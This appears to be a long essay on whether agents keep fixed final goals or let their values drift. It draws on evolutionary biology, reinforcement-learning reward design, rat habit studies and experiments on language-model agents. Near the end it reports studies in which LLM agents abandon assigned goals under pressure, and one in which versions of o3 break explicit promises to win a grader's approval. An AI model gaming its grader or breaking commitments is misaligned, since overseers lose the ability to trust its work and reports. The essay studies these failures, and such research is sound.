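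Within a single life, these agents resemble fixed-goal agents. But in the most successful populations, selection could change the inherited ratings from one generation to the next, so the lineages did not have fixed goals. The first ratings were random, and some must have been disastrous. Agents with those ratings would only have died sooner if they had learned to pursue their aims more efficiently. The simulation is good evidence that fixed aims and flexible behaviour work well together if the aims are compatible with survival. It doesn't show that a lineage with suitable aims gains anything from changing them further.

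Learning can also affect which behaviours become inborn. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, among others, proposed that animals that could learn to cope with a new environment would survive there long enough to evolve inborn ways of coping. Learning may also make these inborn ways evolve faster, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. This happens when learning helps the genetically better-suited animals proportionally more. Suppose one animal succeeds 10 per cent of the time by instinct and another 30 per cent. If learning raises these rates to 11 and 50 per cent, the second animal's advantage grows from a factor of 3 to about 4.5, so selection for its genes strengthens. But if learning raises both rates to 50 per cent, the genetic difference between the animals no longer affects their success, and evolution slows down.

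Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, simulated networks that had to recognise patterns. The networks' genes evolved fastest with a moderate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested how learning affects the evolution of inborn preferences in fruit flies. They bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. In half of the populations in each group, the flies could first learn to avoid the other fruit because it was bitter. Flies that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference than those that could not when selected for orange, but a stronger one when selected for pineapple.

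Kawecki's hypothesis is that the flies already slightly preferred orange, laying about 57 per cent of their eggs on it, so learning could bring the less keen flies up to the level of the others. Flies that strongly disliked pineapple, by contrast, would rarely have tried it and so would not have learned that it was better, while flies more willing to try it would have. Whether or not this is right, a lineage can start by learning that something is useful and end up with descendants that like it from birth. These descendants no longer have to learn it, but they may go on liking it after it stops being useful.

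### When the overhead decides the outcome

Whether an inborn preference beats learning depends a lot on how the world changes. Suppose a fixed preference leads to the right choice with probability *f* and experience leads to it with probability *r*. If the right choice is worth *b* more than the wrong one and learning costs *c*, learning pays on average when

(*r* − *f*)*b* > *c*.

If experience is right 90 per cent of the time and the fixed preference 60 per cent, and *b* is a tenth of an animal's fitness, learning is worth having as long as it lowers fitness by less than 3 per cent. If the fixed preference is also right 90 per cent of the time, learning is not worth any loss of fitness.

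Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, tested this kind of prediction on fruit flies over 30 generations, varying how reliable experience was and how constant the best action was. The two together determined whether the flies evolved to learn. In a second experiment, over 40 generations, flies evolved to learn better about whichever cue was reliable, smell or colour. Improving learning where it is useful is one way for a lineage to limit the resources it uses for learning.

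The average loss also depends on how often food is scarce. On the logarithmic scale of the earlier switching model, a fall from 4 survivors per competitor to 1.2 is a loss of about 1.2 in one generation, six times the break-even cost of 0.20 for an environment that flips every 20 generations. But if the loss is close to zero when food is plentiful, the average stays below 0.20 as long as food is scarce in fewer than about one generation in six. This comparison is rough, since Mery and Kawecki never made selected flies compete directly against controls, and the benefit in the switching model is not the benefit of learning about fruit. Still, De Lisle and Rowe also note that researchers find costs of plasticity relatively often in stressful environments. A flexible lineage that does well in ordinary times may therefore be outcompeted during a famine.

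The fly results probably overstate the overhead that matters for final goals, because they compare flexible animals with less flexible ones, and a drifting agent can be just as flexible as a fixed-goal agent. The heirs who fell in love with upholstery still needed brains, had to learn their trade and made mistakes while learning it. The fixed-goal family's extra overhead comes only from keeping to its purpose, and none of these experiments measured that. But when a fixed-goal agent competes with a rival that simply follows instinct, in a stable world where food is scarce, all the overhead of learning counts and can be enough to make the fixed-goal agent lose.

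## Why would a limited agent value its heuristics for their own sake?

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but people rarely seek food, warmth, company or sex for that reason. They want these things for their own sake, and many people who want sex use contraception. So selection has a single criterion but has produced animals with many final goals, which rarely include that criterion. One explanation is that a bounded agent, which has limited time, information and computing power, does better if it wants some of the means as well as the end. If so, the harness makers might have done better if they had valued their good reputation for its own sake rather than as a way of selling harness.

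A machine's designer faces a similar choice between giving the machine the designer's own objective and giving it different goals that lead to that objective more reliably. Economists often describe evolution as if it were a designer that sets what an animal wants and leaves the animal to decide what to do.

### Inheriting wants instead of instructions

An animal could inherit an instruction for every situation or, like Ackley and Littman's simulated agents, a way of scoring outcomes. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that scoring is better when situations are new. He imagines an animal that repeatedly chooses between two food sources without knowing how much either yields. The effect of food on the number of offspring has stayed the same for many generations, even though the yields may be new. Selection can therefore settle how much the animal likes each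 amount of food, but not which source it should visit this year.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson found that an animal with the right utility function can adapt quickly to any unknown yields using only a simple rule of thumb, with no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does best for all possible yields must behave as if it contained that utility function.

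In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. They gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest payoff theoretically possible. Giving each food a score is also more compact than storing an instruction for every pair. To choose between any two of 100 foods, an animal would need either 4,950 instructions or just 100 scores and the ability to tell which of two numbers is larger.

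This favours the fixed-goal side, because the utility function stays the same while behaviour changes with the surroundings. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores useful ideas from other evolutionary theorists, but allows that Robson's conclusions may be right even if his arguments for them fail.

Robson's animal still wants food rather than offspring. It could in principle want only offspring, try each food, and keep to whichever left it with the most offspring. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) explains why this works badly. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal that tries each once, and picks at random if the results are equal, settles on the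 worse option a third of the time. It would need about 25 trials of each to reduce the chance of this error to 1 per cent, but in a stable population a couple has only two surviving offspring on average. An animal born with a preference for A benefits from its ancestors' trials without making any of its own.

### Wanting as a substitute for knowing

The inherited preference makes up for something the animal doesn't know. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out how strong it should be. Suppose an animal must choose an amount *x*, and its fitness *y* falls with the square of the distance between *x* and some unknown ideal. Ancestral experience points to the amount *s*, and the animal's own observations point to *t*. If λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience, the best choice is

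λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*.

The animal knows *t* but not *s*. It will still make the best choice if it maximises the expected value of

*y* − (λ/(1 − λ))(*x* − *s*)².

The second term is a taste for staying close to *s*. If ancestral experience is three times as precise as the animal's own observations, λ is 3/4 and the taste has a weight of 3. If the animal's own observations are far more precise, the weight is close to zero and the animal wants little except fitness.

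Rayo and Robson suggest, for example, that hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, though rivers are the greater danger overall. A hiker often has good reason to cross a river and can judge the crossing for himself, but he seldom has good reason to approach a polar bear, whatever he thinks he has noticed about it.

In the same model, an animal that knew *s* as well as *t* would need no such taste, because wanting fitness alone would lead it to the best choice. Rayo and Robson think it unrealistic that our ancestors were born with that knowledge. But a family can write down what four generations have learned about lending to strangers. The heirs then have less need to feel that such lending is shameful, if they read and believe the advice.

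### Correcting for bad judgement

People also misjudge evidence they do have. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study an agent that can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It has a clue about each probability, but must interpret both clues by the same rule even if one deserves much more trust. Survival is worth 1 to the agent, and accepting may also give it some pleasure, *u*. It accepts when its estimate of *p*, plus *u*, exceeds its estimate of *q*.

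An agent that interprets its clues correctly does best with *u* = 0, so it should care only about survival. If it misinterprets them, the best *u* depends on its errors in close cases. The best *u* is the one at which two options are equally good on average when the agent, counting the pleasure, feels indifferent between them. Errors in clear cases don't matter, because a slightly stronger liking would not change the decision.

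In one example, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's clue about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent takes at face value. Without any liking for the option, the agent survives 50 per cent of the time. A liking of *u* = 1/3 works best, raising survival to about 52.5 per cent. Knowing *q* would raise it to 55.6 per cent, so the liking makes up for nearly half of what the agent loses through ignorance. But if *u* is 1 or more, the agent always accepts, and survival falls back to 50 per cent.

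A liking can also become harmful when circumstances change. If *q* rises to 2/3, the agent with *u* = 1/3 survives 59.9 per cent of the time, while one with no liking survives 66.7 per cent of the time. If the world alternates between these two values of *q*, the inherited liking is a net benefit only if *q* is 1/3 at least 73 per cent of the time. Learning that the world has changed doesn't easily remove such a liking, because its purpose was to outweigh what people think they have learned.

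Samuelson and Swinkels therefore expect agents to have strong desires about things that change slowly and more room for judgement about things that change fast. The risk of famine persisted through long periods of plenty, so it was useful to want food even when a meal seemed unnecessary. Game changed its movements often, so it was useful for hunters to follow their own information. They also expect agents not to value a means for its own sake when they already understand its results. Someone who wants sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship.

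This argument gives good reason to value some heuristics but little reason to let values drift, because the agent's preferences stay fixed during its life and help most where circumstances have been stable. Samuelson and Swinkels advise people in modern conditions to resist some of these preferences, such as the urge to put on twenty pounds before winter.

### Desires as leftovers

Perhaps people have many final goals partly because their ancestors evolved desires before they could plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) argues that an animal could in principle want only to spread its genes. It would eat because it knew that starving animals have no descendants, and would stop eating sweets if they became harmful. But it would need to understand heredity and the long-run effects of its behaviour, and biologists have worked out much of this only in the last century.

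Evolution instead produced brains that found certain things rewarding, such as sugar, because those things had usually led to more descendants. Selection for reproduction thus gave our ancestors many separate desires, and when they later became able to plan, they planned how to satisfy those desires. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection couldn't have made the many simultaneous changes needed to rebuild the whole motivational system around reproduction in the time available.

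If that is right, the human case is better evidence of what evolution could easily build than of what is best for a bounded agent. Evolution had to add planning to brains that already had desires, whereas a designer can keep a final goal and replace the heuristics that serve it. Yudkowsky also thinks another billion years of selection might produce animals that deliberately maximise their reproduction, much as Hanson predicted for our descendants.

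Millidge applies a similar idea to morality, calling values a "distilled heuristic" of the game theory of cooperation. Someone considering stealing could try to work out who might notice, how they would respond, and how the loss of trust would hurt him later. This would usually take too long, so people follow a rule against stealing. Millidge thinks an agent with enough computing power to work out every case would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense. It might still cooperate, perhaps always, because it had calculated that cooperation was best.

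Extra computing power would reduce an agent's need for rules about means, but the agent would still need a final goal, because game theory can't determine which outcome is best for an agent that has no preferences among outcomes. It might also still need some of the rules. An agent surrounded by others as clever as itself has to predict what they will calculate about it, and that could remain too hard however fast they all become.

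### Rewarding machines for the wrong thing

Researchers have directly tested whether an artificial agent can serve its designer better by pursuing a goal other than the designer's. Their experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring more reward. The reward is a number that the designer can assign to anything.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), agents lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between lives. An agent gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry, and eating satisfied it for only one step. Water earned no points, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of rewarding combinations of hunger and thirst, over lives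 of 75,000 steps.

Many of these rewards produced fitter agents than rewards based on fitness alone, and all of these better rewards penalised thirst. Under the best reward, being hungry and thirsty scored −0.05, while being hungry but not thirsty scored −0.01. The agents therefore disliked thirst for its own sake, although thirst affected their fitness only by stopping them eating. The strength of the dislike had to be about right, because agents that found drinking too rewarding were thirsty less often but did not eat enough.

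With enough experience, these agents' learning method would find the best behaviour for almost any reward, so the dislike of thirst probably helped by making them learn sooner. A second experiment supports this. Agents lived among boxes that contained no food for the first 10,000 steps, after which food began to appear in them. The best reward made opening a box mildly attractive even when the agent stayed hungry. Agents with this reward had learned to open boxes by the time food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

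*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) looked at more specific limits. In most of its experiments, a simulated bird searched a small grid for worms, and the designer wanted it to eat as many as possible. One bird could not see worms until it reached them, and did not remember where it had already looked. Another could not tell two dark squares apart. A third had a faulty model of how wind would move it. The table gives the worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

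| The bird's limit | Moving at random | Rewarded for eating | Best other reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not see or keep track of worms | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Could not tell two dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Misunderstood the wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The comparison agent in the first row kept track of where it had looked. In the other rows, the comparison agent was the best of those that avoided the troublesome squares.

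The bird that could not see worms did best when its reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to actions it had not tried recently as to eating. With eating as its only reward, it did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The other two birds did best with a reward that made them avoid places they could not predict. Without that reward, the bird in the dark room kept walking in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it might come out on the other side.

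The advantage disappeared when an agent had no relevant limit. In another version, birds could see the worms but could plan only a certain number of moves ahead. A special reward did not help birds that could plan eight moves, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere, or birds that could not plan at all. For birds between these extremes, the right reward sometimes helped as much as planning two moves further ahead.

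These improvements are large, but they were found in very small worlds. Sorg and colleagues knew each bird's weakness and chose possible rewards to suit it. They found good weights by running many simulations and counting worms, and they did not adjust the results for the computation this took. A bird could not have done this on its own. The rewards were not too narrowly tuned, though, since the one chosen for the dark room still brought in 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the windy world.

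### Changing the reward while the objective stays fixed

The same researchers later found a way for an agent to adjust its reward as it goes along. In Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, the agent starts with the designer's objective as its reward. At each step it plans a few moves ahead using its current reward, acts, and receives a score from the designer's objective. It then changes its reward slightly, so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions that high scores followed. If θ stands for the weights that make up the reward, the change is

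θ ← θ + α(*rz* − κθ).

Here *r* is the designer's score, and *z* is a fading record of how small changes in the weights would have altered the chance of each recent action. α sets the step size, and κ stops the weights from growing without limit. The weights eventually settle, usually at a point that no small change would improve.

Whether this counts as value drift depends on what we call the agent. The part that plans comes to want different things, and nothing it wanted before gave it a reason to change. But the designer's objective stays the same and determines every change. If we count the whole system as the agent, it has one final goal and is revising an instrumental value. That seems the better description, because the system would stop valuing novelty if novelty stopped leading to worms. Sorg and colleagues also treat the reward as one way of specifying behaviour, which makes it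 more like a strategy than a final goal.

This description holds only while the part that plans can't interfere with the part that scores. A planner that really loved novelty would, like Omohundro's book-lover, have a reason to block revisions. The simulated birds couldn't do this because they planned only a few moves ahead in a world made of squares and worms. A business is less safe, because a sales department rewarded for growth may learn to control the reports the owners use to judge whether growth still serves the family.

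Revising rewards takes computing power that could have gone into planning. To account for this, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, compare two agents with the same computing time per decision. One is divided into an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which chooses the actor's reward. The other is an ordinary agent that uses all its time to plan for the designer's objective. The divided agent did better in several simple worlds and in the board game Othello. They built the simple worlds to illustrate particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often the division would help elsewhere.

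### Auditing a heuristic

An agent can get most of the benefit of a heuristic without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose a right choice earns 10 and a wrong one earns nothing. Planning always finds the right choice but costs 1, so it nets 9. A heuristic costs 0.1 and is right 95 per cent of the time, so it nets 9.4. An agent that normally follows the heuristic but plans one choice in twenty nets

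0.95 × 9.4 + 0.05 × 9 = 9.38.

The audits therefore reduce the agent's earnings by 0.02 per choice, or about 0.2 per cent. An agent that valued the heuristic for its own sake would keep that 0.02, because it would have no reason to check whether the heuristic served anything else.

Now suppose that circumstances change and the heuristic is right only half of the time.

| Method | Heuristic right 95% of the time | Heuristic right 50% of the time |
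|---|---|---|
| Plan every choice | 9 | 9 |
| Follow the heuristic without audits | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| Follow the heuristic and audit one choice in twenty | 9.38 | 5.1 until the agent notices, then at least 9 |

The agent notices by comparing its plan with what the heuristic would have chosen. It must therefore also run the heuristic on the audited choices, which brings the total overhead of auditing to 0.025 per choice. Suppose it gives up the heuristic after two audits in a row find a mistake. If the heuristic is right half the time, this takes six audits on average, or 120 choices. With a good heuristic, a false alarm happens about once in 8,400 choices, and the agent can check a few more cases before it changes anything.

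If a failure lasts for 1,000 choices, the audited agent ends up about 3,600 better off than the unaudited one. The audits are then worth doing if such failures happen more often than about once in 145,000 choices. If failures are rarer than that, the unaudited agent does slightly better.

The example assumes that planning always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that planning is right 90 per cent of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to the heuristic's. When exactly one of the two is right, it is the heuristic about 68 per cent of the time, so an agent that always trusted its plan would often override the heuristic when the heuristic was right. Valuing a heuristic for its own sake prevents this sort of mistake, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. But a fixed-goal agent can also prevent it by recording how often its plans turn out better than the heuristic, and overriding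 the heuristic only when the record supports doing so.

### When results come too late

To keep such a record, an agent has to score results against its final goal soon enough to act on them. Checking a heuristic against a plan can't replace those scores if the plan rests on outdated beliefs. In 1910, for example, a harness maker's plan and his rule of thumb might both have led him to buy more leather, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem.

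Delay can make auditing useless even when the final score is accurate. If each result arrives 1,000 choices late, a failure that lasts for 1,000 choices is over before the agent learns of it. Bratman and colleagues face the same problem when the critic judges a new reward, because the first results partly reflect what the actor was doing before. One of their methods therefore keeps each reward in place for a while before judging it. This method is guaranteed to perform well if results settle within some finite time, and it needs more steps the longer they take to settle.

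Scores can also be too few or too noisy to learn from, as when Robson and Robalino's animal tries to learn from two or three offspring. Such an agent can instead score something that responds sooner, such as its children's health or this year's profit. But then it is using one heuristic to check another, and it still needs some evidence that profit serves the family. It also needs a final goal that it can consult separately from its heuristics, which not every agent has.

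Some mistakes kill the agent before it can learn from them. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose each walk through a snake-infested swamp has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest very ill. Eating a mushroom is more dangerous than taking one walk, but nearly everyone who eats one survives and learns to avoid it. The walker sees only successes until the fatal bite, and has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 walks. An inherited fear of snakes protects him better than learning from his own walks could.

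A group can sometimes check what its members can't check alone. If 1,000 villagers each cross the swamp once, on average one of them dies and the others can find out why. They can then avoid the swamp because they know about the snakes, and start using it again if someone drains it. This works only if they share what they learn and the village can withstand the first death. It doesn't help with a mistake that would kill the whole village at once.

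## Can an agent adapt if its goals cannot be separated from its heuristics?

Christiano expected selection to stop favouring particular values once people could build organisations or machines that plan backwards from distant outcomes. In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, Wei Dai pointed out that many AI researchers seemed to prefer "heuristic soup" designs. Such a system has many rules and habits that together produce useful behaviour, but no explicitly written goal. Wei Dai thought the preference made sense if the researchers were not far-sighted planners themselves.

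Christiano had already argued that a competitor who can't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. But a heuristic soup may reason about the future quite well, even though it has no final goal separate from its habits. Such a system could be the rival that Wei Dai feared would drive out stable but inefficient planners.

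He has been right about the designs so far. The leading AI systems are neural networks that learn by adjusting many internal weights, and no engineer writes a final goal into those weights. In a 2017 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson similarly says that as complex systems grow, it generally gets harder to find small parts that encode values, because "a great many diverse parts" influence what the systems do. Tomasik adds that human brains consist of competing impulses whose relative strength rises and falls, and that future AI might be a society of interacting parts with no overall utility function. But Hanson also thought protected modules for values might still be possible.

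Suppose the harness makers have never asked what their business is for. They have forty rules, such as employing any cousin who asks, closing for funerals, buying hides in autumn and refusing credit to strangers. Some of these look like ends and others like means, but nobody has sorted them. When the farmers buy tractors, the family has to change thirty of the rules. If the family's purpose consists only of its rules, then its purpose has changed too, and the family is a drifting agent. If the family has instead kept its purpose separate from the rules, it can use the purpose to choose new ones. But then somebody has to remember the purpose, teach it to the children and work out what it requires, and this work is part of the overhead *c*.

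A separable goal is a final goal that an agent stores apart from the habits and beliefs that serve it, so that either can change without the other. An agent can keep its final goal fixed for long in a changing world if that goal is separable, but not otherwise. The only question then is how large *c* becomes. The auditing example suggested that consulting a goal now and then can take little effort, but it assumed that the agent had a separable goal to consult.

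### The Obliqueness Thesis

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) gives the most direct argument that advanced agents won't have separable goals. Taylor rejects a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. She also rejects the opposite view, inspired by Land, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making everyone's values the same, and that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which thought doesn't change.

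One of her arguments is that real agents start with preferences that aren't fully consistent, because maximising expected utility in a complex world takes more computation than they have. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. Clever agents will tend to notice such inconsistencies and fix them, so becoming cleverer would change what they want.

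Another argument is that observers can't tell beliefs from values by watching what an agent does. Suppose a family thinks there is an even chance that a car factory will open nearby. Buying a machine for making seats is worth 10 if the factory opens and −4 if it doesn't, so buying has an expected value of 3. A second family puts the chance at two in three, but cares half as much about anything that happens if the factory opens. For this family, buying is worth

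2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 4 = 2.

Both families buy the machine. As long as they can't affect whether the factory opens, they will agree about every other choice too, because the second family's figures are always the first family's multiplied by a constant. They will keep agreeing as news arrives if both revise their beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability.

Taylor considers this argument weaker than her argument from limited computing power. It shows that an outsider may be unable to tell what an agent's final goal is, but the agent may still have a separable goal. One family, for example, might have its purpose written in the front of the account book.

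Her other arguments concern how minds are built. Values that reuse parts of a mind's existing machinery take less code to specify, so some combinations of mind and value are more natural than others. Engineers who try to separate goals from beliefs may fail. For example, if a system searches through an enormous number of possible programs for good predictors, it may find a program with aims of its own that takes over the system. Taylor calls such programs optimization daemons. In humans, language and reflection affect both beliefs and desires. Someone who used to describe altruism as a means to selfish ends can come to describe selfishness as a means to altruistic ends, while behaving much as before.

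A commenter on the essay replied that even if all of this is true, an arbitrarily intelligent agent should still be able to reach any coherent utility function by some path of learning. The commenter was also confident that people could design an "immune system" against daemons, so that an agent would be taken over only if it had knowingly accepted the risk. Taylor's case is indeed mostly about which combinations are likely, and the argument for fixed-goal agents requires only that some be possible and competitive. But the reply gives little reason to hope that existing human values will last, because they are stored in brains, and nobody chose how brains store them.

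The size of the effect is also unclear. On one scale, 90 degrees would mean that intelligence and values are independent, and 0 would mean that they are locked together. Taylor guessed about 3 degrees, and the commenter guessed 60. Taylor added that she wasn't sure what question she was answering.

### Values made of shards

Shard theory makes a similar claim about how people form values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's view that human values are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. They call these influences shards. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough such episodes, the person has a friendship shard that affects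 what they do when friends are around.

Some researchers describe AI systems in similar terms. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes an example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Such a pattern gains or loses influence over the robot's behaviour through selection. The robot's designers may have wanted a clean room, but the pattern does not represent that goal, so if the detector started responding to children's toys, the robot would grab them.

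If all values were like the trash-grabbing pattern, an agent could adapt only by acquiring new patterns, and no separate goal would guide which ones it acquired. Human friendship seems different. When a friend moves abroad, people look up trains, save money and learn to use a video call, even though none of these has led to the friend's smile before. This requires them to represent the friend, and what they want for the friend, separately from the habits that used to bring them together. A shard that supports such planning is a small separable goal. A person may well have dozens of these goals and no master goal, but the goals can still stay fixed while the plans change.

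The harder problem for someone with many shards is the balance between them. A new job may activate the ambition shard every day and the friendship shard twice a year. Each goal could stay the same while the person's life came to serve a different mix of them. This resembles the savers and spenders, except that the shift happens within one person.

### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Psychologists can test whether an animal keeps what it wants separate from what it does. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, gave rats one type of food pellet for pressing a lever and another type for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two types, so that it came to dislike that type. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever but delivered no food. Rats that disliked the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats that disliked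 the free ones.

The rats had never pressed the lever and received a nasty pellet, so the drop in pressing can't have come from practice. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever produced those pellets with their separate knowledge that the pellets were now bad. Withholding the food during the test was essential, because otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that pressing produced nasty pellets.

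In a follow-up the next year, Adams compared rats that had earned food with 100 presses and rats that had earned it with 500. The rats with 100 presses behaved like those in the earlier study, but the rats with 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat.

A little notation shows what may have changed. The value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) *U*(*o*),

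where *P* is the chance that the action leads to outcome *o*, *U* is how much the animal wants that outcome, and the sum covers all the outcomes. A planner stores *P* and *U* separately and works out *Q* when it needs to. A habit stores only *Q*.

Suppose pressing produces a pellet half the time, a pellet is worth 4, and resting is worth 1. Then *Q* for pressing is 2, and both the planner and the habitual agent press. If illness lowers the value of a pellet to −2, the planner calculates a new *Q* of −1 and rests at once. The habitual agent keeps pressing because its stored *Q* is still 2. If each press moves the stored *Q* a tenth of the way towards the value of what that press brought, the agent needs three presses with nasty pellets before it prefers to rest. Habit mixes the goal into the heuristic in the sense that the agent can't tell from the stored 2 whether pellets are likely and mildly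 nice or unlikely and delicious.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Planning controls behaviour early on because it makes better use of scarce experience. But errors build up over long chains of calculation, so after hundreds of presses the stored value becomes more reliable. This arrangement is sensible for a bounded agent for the same reasons that built-in likings were useful to Samuelson and Swinkels's agents, but it fails when the world changes after the habit has taken over.

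The long-trained rats are a weaker counterexample than they might seem. They refused the pellets when offered them, so they still had the relevant preference, stored apart from the habit. They kept pressing the lever because they didn't consult that preference first, not because they had come to want lever-pressing in place of food. An agent like that can have perfectly stable goals and still adapt badly.

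Habits seem harder to induce in people than in rats, at least in a laboratory. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reported five experiments that tried to make people insensitive to devalued rewards by training them for longer, and all five failed. Perhaps people consult their goals more readily than rats do, or perhaps a few sessions at a computer can't produce a habit as strong as reaching for a light switch in one's childhood home. The failures are mild evidence that people can separate their goals from their heuristics, but the rewards were trivial, and no controlled trial has tested what people do when something as important as a career loses its value.

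### Agents with a written goal

Language models allow another kind of test, in which researchers write a goal into an agent's instructions and watch whether its behaviour follows. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions might tell an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Other messages, such as worried emails from clients, would then press it to pursue profit. The drift score measured how far this pressure reduced the share of the available budget that the agent put into suitable stocks. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2.

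When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Blunt demands to change course swayed the models less than appeals to their trained tendency to be helpful, such as an email about the needs of pension funds. So the models had something like values of their own, which competed with the written goal. Much firmer instructions, which told the agent to ignore everything else, removed most of the drift.

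But firm instructions were not enough when the agent had to change what it was doing. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit as a means until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. This is a small version of the harness family's problem with growth. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better, almost always returning to its original goal even after 64 rounds. In 240 runs it never put new money into the wrong stocks, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. All the models were worse at selling what they already held than at choosing what to buy next.

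Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. They replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long message that repeated a single token. This kept the same amount of text between the instructions and the test, but drift was mostly low. When they instead filled the history with examples of the agent answering in gibberish, drift rose with the number of examples. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so they treat the evidence as suggestive.

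If they are right, some of the loyalty in the simpler test was also imitation. An agent that has bought low-emission stocks twenty times can keep buying them without consulting its goal. In a stable world, nobody could distinguish that agent from one that uses its goal, just as nobody could tell the two groups of rats apart before the food went bad.

Newer models resist pressure better, but some still continue drift that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that seven models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure in the same simulated market. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Several kept drifting in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Other models often named the correct goal but failed to act on it. When they took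 over from a longer simulation in which the goal had switched, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings.

Some of this was confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions didn't explicitly tell it to reinvest existing holdings, and stopped when they did. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed its instructions to require low emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version that reasons at length before answering usually switched. Reasoning didn't help in every test, but here it seems to have made the model consult its instructions.

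These agents drifted even though their goal was a sentence in a prompt, which is as separate from their habits as a goal can be. So an agent must both store its goal separately and act on it when its habits favor something else. The improvement between the two studies suggests that developers can train this skill. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so the drift scores are out of date. The experiments also concern assigned goals, and a model that abandons an assigned goal may be following deeper values that never changed.

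### Goals that emerge in training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment closer to the one with rats. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when an automatic grader approves of its answer. The model might learn habits that tend to win approval, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader's criteria stay the same, so the researchers changed what models believed about the criteria. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers didn't just state the criteria in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve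 them or recognise a test.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
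|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

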